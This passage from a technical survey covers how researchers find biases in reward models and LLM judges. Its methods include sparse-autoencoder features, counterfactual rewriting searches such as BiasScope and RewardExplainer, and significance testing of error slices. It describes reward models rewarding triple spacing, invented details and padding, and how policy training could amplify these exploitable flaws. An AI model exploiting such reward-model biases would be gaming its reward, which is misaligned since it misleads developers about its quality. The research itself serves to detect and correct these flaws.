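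GPT-5.1 and Claude also gave about 6 points less credit than people did for fulfilling harmful requests. Counting this difference as a judge error would be a mistake if the human votes are like those Movva and colleagues examined in LMArena, where the unsafe response often won.

Wedgwood and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. They think the feature for fulfilling harmful requests explains some of the gap, because it was active in about 25% of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not. About four of the 32 features are active for each pair, so the average feature is active on about 12.5% of pairs. Their explanation therefore depends on how common this feature is across all pairs.

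A repeat of the analysis used GPT-5.1 on 10,418 pairs from two Reddit forums. On legal advice, Reddit users highly rated automated replies that point to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. GPT-5.1 was also more cautious than users about advice to sue or install surveillance equipment. But it agreed with users on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their preferences may differ that much, or the labels may have been reversed by accident. If they were reversed, the true agreement would be about 70%, the same as in the main dataset, and the differences would change direction. The labels need checking before anyone relies on these results.

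An investigator with several judges should fit a separate regression for each. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that Skywork lacked the length bias of the other three. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

### Features inside a reward model

The embeddings in these studies come from a separate network, so they may lack properties that the judge responds to. When a reward model's parameters are available, researchers can train the autoencoder on its internal activations instead. Shi and colleagues did this for a reward model trained on safety data, with 16,384 features of which 64 are active at a time. They score each feature by how differently it behaves on the responses that the dataset labels as chosen and rejected:

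$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+}+h_i^{-}+C},$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the feature's total activations on chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $h^{+}+h^{-}$ over all features. GPT-4o rated most of the 100 highest-scoring features as highly relevant to safety. As with human preference data, the score depends on the labels and doesn't by itself reveal the reward model's errors.

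*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses such features to detect errors caused by rewording. It covers four reward models, including two from the Skywork series that rank near the top of RewardBench. The study starts with pairs of responses that the model orders correctly, then rewords both responses without changing their meaning until the model prefers the wrong one. It then tests whether a small classifier can tell the altered pairs from the originals, using either the model's raw activations or the sparse features.

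On the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, the classifier was right 51% to 56% of the time with raw activations, which is close to guessing, and 92% to 95% of the time with sparse features. On questions about common misconceptions, it was right 68% to 82% of the time with raw activations and 79% to 96% with sparse features. Both versions average over all the tokens in a response, but the sparse version first sets weak activations to zero for each token. This may explain part of its advantage, because a feature that is strongly active on one word can then remain visible in the average.

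It is less clear that the classifier detects instability. GPT-4o reworded the altered pairs in this comparison, and the reward model's preference flipped on them, so a classifier that only recognised GPT-4o's rewording would also do well. Testing the classifier on reworded pairs whose preference did not flip would show whether it detects more than the rewording.

Suppressing the features whose activations had risen most restored the right preference on 26% to 44% of the reworded harmlessness pairs. This is more direct evidence that these features contribute to the flips, though most of the flips have other causes or need a different correction. The suppression also caused new errors. Only 77% to 92% of the original pairs kept their correct order, and one Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83% to 60%.

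Slice discovery can use a preference flip under rewording as a sign of error without new human labels, provided the rewording preserves the meaning. The study uses the features to detect and correct these flips. To find slices, an investigator would also have to describe the features involved and look for ordinary responses in which they are active.

### Correlations, incomplete descriptions and rare features

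A feature can predict a judge's verdicts without influencing them. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause human preferences, and the same uncertainty applies to a judge's preferences. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example with simpler features. An LLM judge preferred stories by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred them 55.2% of the time. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and engagement. It may reward short sentences, or something else that often accompanies them. Controlling for length rules out only one alternative, and finding the cause would require testing the judge on edited stories.

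The descriptions can mislead even when the features are real. The average fidelity in Movva and colleagues' study was 0.33. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass their test, and a description at that level accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature's activation. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is unavoidable, because marks of −1, 0 and +1 can't exactly match activations that vary continuously. Wedgwood and colleagues tested descriptions only on pairs with large activations, where a description is most likely to fit, so their 18 valid descriptions may fit ordinary pairs less well.

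The description of a feature can leave out important information, as Shi and colleagues' highest-ranked feature shows. GPT-4o described it as text that engages in or promotes harmful content. But its score was 0.59, and by their formula a positive score means the feature is more active in the chosen responses, which are supposed to be safer. Perhaps the feature is also active in refusals that name the harm.

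Sparse autoencoders learn rare features poorly, which is their most serious gap for slice discovery because the slices that an average hides tend to be small. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that the average training update to a feature's direction is proportional to the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active, so a feature present in 1% of pairs gets a tenth of the update of one present in 10%. In an experiment on bird photographs, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no usable feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether autoencoders learn the same features each time, reports that a badly chosen limit on the number of active features also makes them merge true features or ignore some.

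A longer list of features helps find more distinct ones. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct features with a list of 32 and 72 with a list of 128, although a larger share of the longer list was redundant. Scoring can still push rare features down the ranking. In Shi and colleagues' formula with $C = 100$, a feature with total activations of 300 on chosen responses and 100 on rejected ones scores 0.40, while a feature with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02 despite having the same ratio.

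Researchers who have tried sparse features on reward models disagree about their value. An early post, *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, expresses doubt that its version of the method could find misleading features in a large dataset without guidance, since it had missed some that affected the reward. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases directly. Their first attempts with sparse features were reportedly less successful.

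Movva and colleagues found that their sparse features predicted human labels more often than principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles from individual pairs. They took the ten leading sparse features and ten principles on each of five datasets. Of the 50 from each method, 43 sparse features and 28 principles significantly predicted the labels. The principles were broader and missed the preference for unsafe responses in LMArena. But when both sets were included in one regression, 21 principles still added information that the sparse features lacked.

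## Proposing biases with a language model and testing them by rewriting

An investigator can test whether an attribute itself changes a judge's verdict by editing a response to add or remove the attribute, then having the judge score both versions, which form a counterfactual pair. The edit changes as little else as possible, so a consistent difference in scores is evidence that the attribute causes it.

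The investigator still has to know which attributes to test. UNMASK, which has its own edit test, had a language model propose patterns from the texts alone. The methods below also show the language model which responses scored highly or where the judge went wrong.

Some earlier searches find examples of a reward model's errors without describing the general bias they reflect. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for responses it scores wrongly. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that such examples are hard to turn into a description of a general bias. A developer can add them to the training data, but still won't know which other responses the reward model will misjudge.

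### Measuring a bias with edited responses

Wang and colleagues define an attribute as a description in words together with a yes-or-no test of whether a text fits it. The bias strength of a reward model $R$ towards an attribute $A$ is the average change in reward when a response gains the attribute:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $i$ runs over the counterfactual pairs for that prompt. A judge $J$ that only compares responses has no reward to subtract, so its bias strength is a win rate:

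$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\; J(x, y^{i}_{A=1}, y^{i}_{A=0}),$$

where $J(\cdot)$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. An attribute counts as a bias of the reward model if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people.

Suppose adding an attribute changes the reward by +1.5, +0.9 and −0.3 on three prompts, and the judge prefers the original on two of them and rates the other a tie. Then $R(A) = 0.7$ and $J(A) = 0.5/3 \approx 0.17$, so the attribute is a bias. The arbitrary offset $c(x)$ in the reward cancels because both versions answer the same prompt.

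Wang and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no editing. It compares the average reward of sampled responses with the attribute to that of sampled responses without it. They decided against it because many attributes are too rare to sample. It would also bring back the problem of correlation, since responses with headings, for instance, may also be longer.

### An evolutionary search

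Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as how-to guides, conspiracy theories and made-up events. One language model then invented scenarios for each topic, and another wrote prompts for each scenario. They used invented prompts because they found it hard to extract coherent, non-toxic groups from public chat logs.

Six open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model then read several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposed attributes that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores it saw and asked what the low-scoring answers had in common. The language model therefore looked for flaws in the answers that the reward model had scored highest. The instructions didn't mention reward models, so that it wouldn't list biases already known from the literature.

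After merging similar proposals, the search keeps 64 candidates and improves them over five rounds. In each round, GPT-5 mini adds every candidate attribute to responses for 16 or 32 prompts, which gives estimates of $R(A)$ and $J(A)$. The search drops candidates with low rewards or high win rates, then keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations of each of these 16 for the next round. In total, the search tests $64 + 4 \times 64 = 320$ candidates and returns 10.

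The history of one attribute shows what the later rounds add.

| Step | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first candidate came from a single sampled response with a typo. The reward model correctly penalised typos and doubled words, so a search that stopped there would have found no bias in this direction. The search reached extra spaces only as a variation on these errors.

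Wang and colleagues compared the five-round search with three-round and one-round versions that tested the same number of candidates. The five-round search found the most biases and the strongest ones, and the one-round search found the fewest. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

### Biases of a leading reward model

The search selects candidates with extreme scores on small samples, so some of those scores will be due to chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the final candidates on a validation set of other prompts. This time, three models from different companies did the rewriting: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A candidate passed if the pooled results showed both a higher reward and a win rate below 0.5, each significant after a Bonferroni correction. Up to five candidates per topic usually passed. The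 researchers then removed duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

The last stage used a test set that was not used in the search. For each candidate, Wang and colleagues computed one p-value per rewriter and doubled the median, so a candidate could pass only if at least two rewriters produced the effect. They then multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates, and required it to be below 0.01. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows four of these and two that failed, with results in the order GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku, Grok.

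| Topic | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional in case of distress | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Yes |
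| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% | Yes |
| Python debugging | Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
| TikTok ideas | Long bullets instead of short ones | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

The triple-spacing result is hard to dismiss. For a reward gap of 1.2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the triple-spaced version 77% of the time, but the judge preferred it 2% of the time.

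The uncited quotation led Wang and colleagues to a broader bias. In one example, the edit added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief to a statement that the model couldn't provide information about a newspaper article. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a more general attribute by hand, which covers specific false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as adding the quotation, but the judge preferred the edited version only 15.6% of the time. The search had found a real failure but described only a special case of it, so Wang and colleagues recommend reading the pairs as well as the descriptions.

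The TikTok row shows why one rewriter isn't enough. Long bullets appeared to raise reward by more than 6 points when GPT-5 mini made the edits, but by at most 1 point with the other two rewriters. GPT-5 mini was also the only rewriter used during the search, which could favour attributes that have larger effects with its edits. Of the 17 candidates, 12 had their largest effect with GPT-5 mini, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

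The test also checks the reward model and the judge separately. Two rewriters must produce the effect on each, but they needn't be the same two, so a bias can be confirmed when only one rewriter produces both effects. For the attribute about mistakes that lead to discovery, Grok's edits barely changed the reward, and the judge slightly preferred Claude Haiku's edits. Only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly raised the reward and lowered the win rate. The same is true of a confirmed attribute that encourages conspiracy theorists to gather evidence. The other eight confirmed biases meet the definition with at least two rewriters.

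All these results come from testing one family of reward models. Wang and colleagues say that the cost of the Claude judge limited the scope, and that a wider range of reward models still needs testing.

### The same attribute on different prompts

Wang and colleagues searched one topic at a time because a reward model may favour an attribute on some prompts and not on others. They checked this with seven formatting attributes, including bold type, lists and emojis. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the reward model favoured only bold type. On 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Testing only on the broad mixture would have missed the bias towards lists.

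For a prompt slice $g$ with a share $w_g$ of the data, let $R_g(A)$ be the bias strength within that slice. The overall bias strength is then

$$R(A) = \sum_g w_g\, R_g(A),$$

so positive and negative effects can cancel. Triple spacing is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics, with 240 examples each.

| Topic | Change in reward from triple spacing |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
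| The model's own consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| High school maths | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect was positive on 13 topics and negative on 7, and the average over all 20 is only +0.07. A test on an even mixture of these topics would probably find no bias, even though the reward model scores text with triple spaces, an obvious defect, higher on questions about conspiracy theories. The failure depends on both a response attribute (triple spaces) and a prompt slice (mostly conversational questions that call for plain prose). A search over prompts alone would also miss it, because the reward model may do well on these topics when both responses have normal spacing.

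The reward result needs to be compared with human preferences on the same slice, because not every combination of this kind is a failure. People may also prefer lists in how-to guides, in which case the reward model is right to score them higher there.

The search discovers attributes automatically but relies on people to write the topics, so it would not have covered conspiracy theories if nobody had listed them. An investigator could automate the choice of topics with the methods from earlier sections. After a search has found an attribute, a rewriter can add it to responses for thousands of varied prompts, which yields one change in reward per prompt. Slice Finder or a clustering method can then use these changes as its error signal and find groups of prompts where the change is unusually high. This step needs no human labels, though people still have to confirm that the attribute is undesirable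 in the slices it returns.

### What the proposer overlooks

The search found no biases in thirteen topics, either because the reward model has none there or because the search missed them. To test the proposal step, Wang and colleagues planted biases involving three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used the same reward model as both the reward model and the judge. For responses with the attribute, they raised its score by a fixed amount $b$ when it acted as the reward model and lowered it by $b$ when it acted as the judge. They also added random noise to represent all other influences on the score.

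The language model often proposed the planted opening even when the noise was much larger than the bias. Wang and colleagues infer that it doesn't strictly look for attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may list noticeable features of the responses instead, which would help it find visible biases but help little with subtle ones.

The frequency of the attribute mattered more. Success was highest when the sampled responses included substantial numbers both with and without the attribute, because there is nothing to compare if nearly all or none have it. Each condition had only ten trials, so a success rate of 50% has a confidence interval from about 24% to 76%.

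Wang and colleagues conclude that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. The test supports this conclusion for formatting, but all three planted attributes are easy to see, so it provides no evidence about less visible biases, such as a preference for slightly wrong dates. The test also covers only the first proposals, and later rounds can reach attributes that no sampled response contains, as they did with triple spacing.

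### BiasScope

A similar search works for LLM judges. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a library of seven known biases and expands it by causing a judge to make mistakes. It uses RewardBench pairs in which one response is labelled as better. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse response so that it appeals to a randomly chosen bias from the library. The judge then compares the pair and explains its choice.

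When the judge picks the worse response, BiasScope prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth. Lai and colleagues call this error cascading and expect the longer explanation to expose more biases. The teacher model then lists the biases it finds in the explanation and merges those that overlap. The explanation may not describe the judge's reasoning accurately, but BiasScope uses it only to suggest biases to test.

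To test a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the worse response in every pair of JudgeBench to display it. JudgeBench is a benchmark labelled for objective correctness in coding, maths, reasoning and general knowledge. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate goes into the library and the cycle repeats, up to four times. The accepted biases include a preference for novel information and a preference for answers that match the source text exactly.

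| Judge | Accepted biases | Original error rate | Average error rate with accepted biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The error rate rose by 6.9 points on average, but some rise is guaranteed because BiasScope accepts only candidates that increase the error rate. Suppose rewriting changes the verdict on 100 of 400 test pairs. If a candidate has no real effect, so that each change is equally likely to create or remove an error, it would pass 46% of the time. Such candidates that passed would show an average rise of about 2 points. The observed rises are larger, so the edits probably mislead the judges, but an unknown number of the accepted biases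 could be spurious. A significance test like that of Wang and colleagues would remove many of them.

Lai and colleagues conclude that judges are more vulnerable in simple domains, because errors rose most in maths, by 11.1 points. But maths started with the lowest error rate, 32% on average compared with 43% to 48% in the other domains. If the edits just made verdicts more random, error rates in every domain would move towards 50%, and the rate in maths would rise most. Lai and colleagues also observe that stronger Qwen2.5 models have fewer biases. The 14B model had fewer than half as many as the 1.5B model, but its error rate rose by more than twice as much.

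Lai and colleagues chose these small judges because of the cost of closed models. They also used BiasScope to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench that strong language models and people checked. Four of five powerful models did no better than guessing on it, so the weakness isn't limited to small judges.

### RewardExplainer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation is a short statement, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context", and is tested with two edits. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward.

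Before any rewriting, a language model checks that the behaviour is present in one response and absent or much weaker in the other, and copies the phrases that show it. The rewriter concentrates its changes on those phrases. This helped most with removal, the harder edit. GPT-5 mini rated removals 9.32 out of 10 for making only the necessary changes, compared with 7.97 when the rewriter wasn't given the phrases. For additions, the ratings were 9.60 with the phrases and 9.38 without.

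He and colleagues first trained the explainer on about 4,800 examples with explanations written by GPT-4o. They then trained it to favour explanations that had passed both edits over ones that hadn't. Even after this training, most plausible-sounding explanations failed at least one edit. The final versions, for three reward models, passed both edits 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's own explanations.

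A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test accepts any change in the right direction, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, independently of the other, 25% of explanations would pass by chance. If the reward model favours longer text, many explanations would also pass because of length, since adding a behaviour tends to lengthen a response and removing one tends to shorten it.

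To find biases, He and colleagues take 50 pairs for each reward model and keep an explanation only if it meets two conditions. The reward model's preference must disagree with a clear human preference on that pair, and the explanation must pass both edits. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six biases:

- padding with redundant text
- polished, prestigious wording
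- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope beyond the question
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer seem more credible

Fifty pairs is a small sample for this purpose. If the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of them, about 12 pairs would remain. With three explanations per pair and a 45% pass rate, all six biases together would be based on about 17 explanations.

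The two conditions also don't show that people dislike the behaviour. Suppose a reward model scores a wrong answer with clear steps above a right answer in one dense paragraph. Adding steps to the right answer raises its reward, and removing them from the wrong one lowers it, so "uses clear steps" passes both edits on a pair where the reward model is wrong. But people like clear steps too, and chose the other answer because it was correct. Excluding such cases depends on GPT-5.5's filter. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the reference judge evaluate the edited pair.

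Further evidence comes from retraining. For each bias, He and colleagues added the behaviour to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other response. This raised RM-Mistral's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests for such weaknesses, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounts for only about 2.5 points of the gain. The difference was larger on JudgeBiasBench, a similar benchmark, where the model scored 74.5% after training on the bias examples and 70.1% after training on ordinary data. For the Skywork model, which had the highest scores before retraining, the advantage over ordinary data was less than half a point on both benchmarks.

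### What else a rewrite changes

An edit can change more than the attribute it targets. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the lower-scoring response says four. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure to that response raised its reward by 5.7, whereas removing the description from the better response lowered its reward by only 0.7. The added description may well have contradicted the claim about four legs, in which case the reward model was responding to correctness.

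Wang and colleagues tell the rewriter to make minimal edits and keep length and tone about the same, and they avoid attributes that need large changes. For 16 of the 17 candidates, more than 91% of the rewritten responses had the intended attribute. A language model that saw only an original and its rewrite named essentially the right attribute 93% of the time. These checks show that the attribute is the most visible change, but the reward may depend on a less visible one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the attribute is completely separated from other changes, and rely on agreement between three rewriters. This protects against unintended changes that only one rewriter tends to make, but all three may still share some.

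Their published examples suggest that some of the biases may arise because the reward model prefers almost any addition to a bare refusal. In eight of the nine pairs given for the uncited quotation, the mental health suggestion and the mistakes that lead to discovery (three pairs each), the original response is a refusal or says that the model can't check the claim. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the same refusals would show how much of the effect comes from the attribute.

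The comparison is also uneven. The definition calls for rewriting both versions, but Wang and colleagues used the original response as the version without the attribute, to save money. Let $\tau$ be the effect of the attribute and $s$ the effect of everything else that the rewriter changes. The measured difference is then

$$\big(R_0 + \tau + s\big) - R_0 = \tau + s,$$

where $R_0$ is the reward of the original. He and colleagues cite a correction by Reber and colleagues (2024) that rewrites the response twice. In this case, the rewriter would first add the attribute and then remove it again, and the investigator would compare those two versions. If the second pass adds few side effects of its own, both versions contain $s$ and the difference is close to $\tau$.

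### When the reference judge has the same bias

In the search by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides which attributes count as undesirable. If it shares the reward model's preference for an attribute, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search discards that attribute. Judges share many errors, probably including the preference for concrete structures and measurable processes that Wedgwood and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not in people. The search would probably miss this preference in a reward model.

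Wang and colleagues reply that the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people, as readers can check from the examples, so the choice of judge shouldn't matter much if the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. This is a good answer to the worry that the judge's peculiar dislikes create false biases, particularly since the researchers also reviewed the candidates by hand. It doesn't address biases the search missed because of the judge, since those never reached the review.

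The other two methods depend less on a second judge's preferences. BiasScope counts errors against objectively correct answers, so it only works on questions that have them. RewardExplainer starts from human preferences but relies on GPT-5.5 to decide which behaviours are superficial. For matters of taste, an investigator could keep the same search and ask people to compare a sample of edited pairs, including pairs that test attributes that raise the reward and that the judge also prefers.

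### Biases that a policy may never show

An edit can create text that no policy would write. For example, none of the sampled responses had triple spaces between words, so a bias involving them currently causes no errors on ordinary outputs. Of the ten confirmed biases, four involved attributes found in fewer than 2% of sampled responses, and three involved attributes found in more than 10%. Even a common attribute changes a verdict only when its effect on the reward is larger than the margin by which the better response would otherwise win.

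Wang and colleagues concede that a policy may never learn some of these biases. They still consider them worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which ones will emerge when a developer trains a policy against the reward model.

A standard result about this training shows why prediction is hard. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original policy. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. If responses with and without an attribute otherwise earn the same rewards, the attribute's share $p$ changes to $p'$, where

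$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\tau/\beta}.$$

One confirmed bias favours brief explanations in brackets, which appeared in 5.5% of responses about the model's consciousness and raised the reward by about 1.7. With $\beta = 1$, their share would rise to about 24%. If one response in a million had triple spaces, training would raise that to about three in a million with $\beta = 1$, but to about 10% with $\beta = 0.1$. Actual training may not get that far, because it can only reinforce triple spaces if the policy happens to produce them.

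## Testing whether a slice's high error rate is real

The searches described so far examine many groups and return the ones with the most errors. Even if the judge is equally likely to fail everywhere, the worst of many groups will appear to have a high error rate, so a search nearly always returns something. Some of the returned groups will be spurious slices, whose high error rate comes from chance or from the search and does not recur on new data.

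### The worst of 50 clusters

Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of all inputs, whatever their content. An investigator sorts 2,000 labelled items into 50 clusters of 40, using only the embeddings of the prompts. A cluster contains 8 errors on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.5$ errors, or 6.3 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst cluster should show an error rate of about

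$$20\% + 2.25 \times 6.3\% \approx 34\%.$$

An exact binomial calculation gives 14.0 errors out of 40, or 35%.

If the investigator had named this cluster in advance, 14 errors would be fairly good evidence of a problem, since the probability of 14 or more is 1.9%. But the investigator chose the cluster because it had so many errors. A cluster with 13 errors is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and in 89% of such datasets at least one of the 50 clusters has that many. If the investigator labels 40 new items from the worst cluster, the expected number of errors is 8 again.

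In this example the errors had no influence on the clusters, so correcting for 50 tests is enough and no new data are needed. The correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%, and a cluster needs 17 errors (42.5%) to meet it. Correcting for the number of tests is also enough for any other groups defined before anyone looks at the errors. For example, the citation judge's entry-type slice would easily pass a test corrected for its nine fields.

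Domino, Spotlight and the other methods that look for errors while forming groups don't meet this condition. A method that gives errors enough weight could put all 400 errors in the example into ten clusters of 40. Those ten would have an error rate of 100% and the other forty would have no errors, although the true rate is 20% everywhere. Even a small weight can inflate a cluster's error rate. If a method swaps 6 correct verdicts in the cluster with 14 errors for 6 errors just outside its border, the rate rises from 35% to 50%.

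### Freezing the slice and testing it on new data

The usual remedy is to search for slices in one part of the labelled data, the discovery split, and test them on another, the confirmation split. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes this procedure for pattern searches in general. Investigators may choose candidates from the discovery split on any grounds, and they only have to correct for the number they test. If they search the 863 possible slices of the earlier judge log and test ten of them on the confirmation split, they correct for ten tests.

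Before looking at any confirmation labels, the investigator freezes everything that determines which items belong to a slice. For a slice defined by a written condition, this is the condition itself. For a cluster, it includes the embedding model, the cluster's centre and the membership cut-off.

The frozen rule must not use the reference label. Eyuboglu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both define slicing functions that take the correct label as an input, and such a function can recreate a spurious slice on new data. Suppose two Domino clusters cover the same kind of prompt but had error rates of 50% and 10% on the discovery split. With the judge's choice placed first and $\gamma = 10$, the label term favours the 50% cluster by a factor of $(0.5/0.1)^{10} \approx 9.8$ million for each new error, and the 10% cluster by $(0.9/0.5)^{10} \approx 357$ for each correct verdict. Nearly all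 new errors then join the 50% cluster and nearly all correct verdicts join the 10% cluster, so their error rates on the confirmation split will be near 100% and 0%, whatever the true rates are. Assigning new items by embedding alone, as suggested earlier for Domino, avoids this.

Once the labels in a confirmation split have influenced a decision, they can't independently test the result. For example, if a developer rewrites the judge's prompt after seeing which slices failed, testing the new prompt independently requires different labels. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of reporting questions for people who use LLM judges, covers how they made their test set, which models and prompts they tried, and whether they publish tuning results. A report on slices needs this information too, along with the number of slices tested.

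### Correcting for the number of slices

With ten slices and no correction, the chance that at least one ordinary slice passes at the 5% level is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of slices $m$, which limits the probability of confirming any spurious slice to 5%. False-discovery-rate control instead limits the expected share of confirmed slices that are spurious. The most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and confirms the first $k$ slices.

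Suppose ten slices have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and five values above 0.1.

| Method | What it limits to 5% | Slices confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any spurious slice | 2 |
| Holm | Chance of any spurious slice | 3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of spurious slices | 5 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Expected share of spurious slices | 1 |

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/10$, the next with $0.05/9$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni without further assumptions and never confirms fewer slices, so it is the better choice when all the p-values are available.

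Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Tests of non-overlapping slices against a fixed baseline are independent, and tests of overlapping slices are usually positively correlated because the slices share errors. Benjamini–Yekutieli needs no such assumption, but with ten tests it divides each threshold by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10} \approx 2.9$. This can make it stricter than Holm, as the table shows and as Hämäläinen and Webb warn.

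The choice of correction depends on how much harm a false discovery would do. A developer who will have people review each confirmed slice can accept a few spurious ones, so Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable, and Ravuru and Srivastava use it in UNMASK. Someone planning to publish a claim that a judge fails on Polish legal questions should use Holm or Bonferroni.

The investigator can also drop slices that are too small to reach significance. If the baseline error rate is 20%, a slice with three confirmation items has a p-value of at least $0.2^3 = 0.008$, even if the judge is wrong on all three. It can't reach a threshold of 0.005, so testing it only makes the correction stricter for the other slices. Dropping it is legitimate because the decision depends on the slice's size, not its errors.

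In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the worst groups found by a search pass a significance test on separate data. They trained classifiers on tables of personal and financial records and searched for combinations of conditions under which the classifiers did badly. To test a group, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance from the separate data and counted how often a subset did at least as badly as the group. They then applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for multiple testing.

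On census records of 199,523 people, a basic search returned five groups with an average of 25 members. The classifier's AUC on them was 0.95 lower than on the whole dataset, close to the maximum possible gap, but only one of the five passed the test. When Siegl and colleagues made the search favour larger groups with balanced classes, the five worst groups had an average of 6,753 members, and the AUC on them was only 0.05 lower. All five passed, as did 99 of the top 100. On a dataset of 690 credit applications, the search found 41 groups using AUC, and none passed. Most collections of human-labelled judge verdicts are closer in size to the credit dataset than to the census.

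### Reporting the size of the effect

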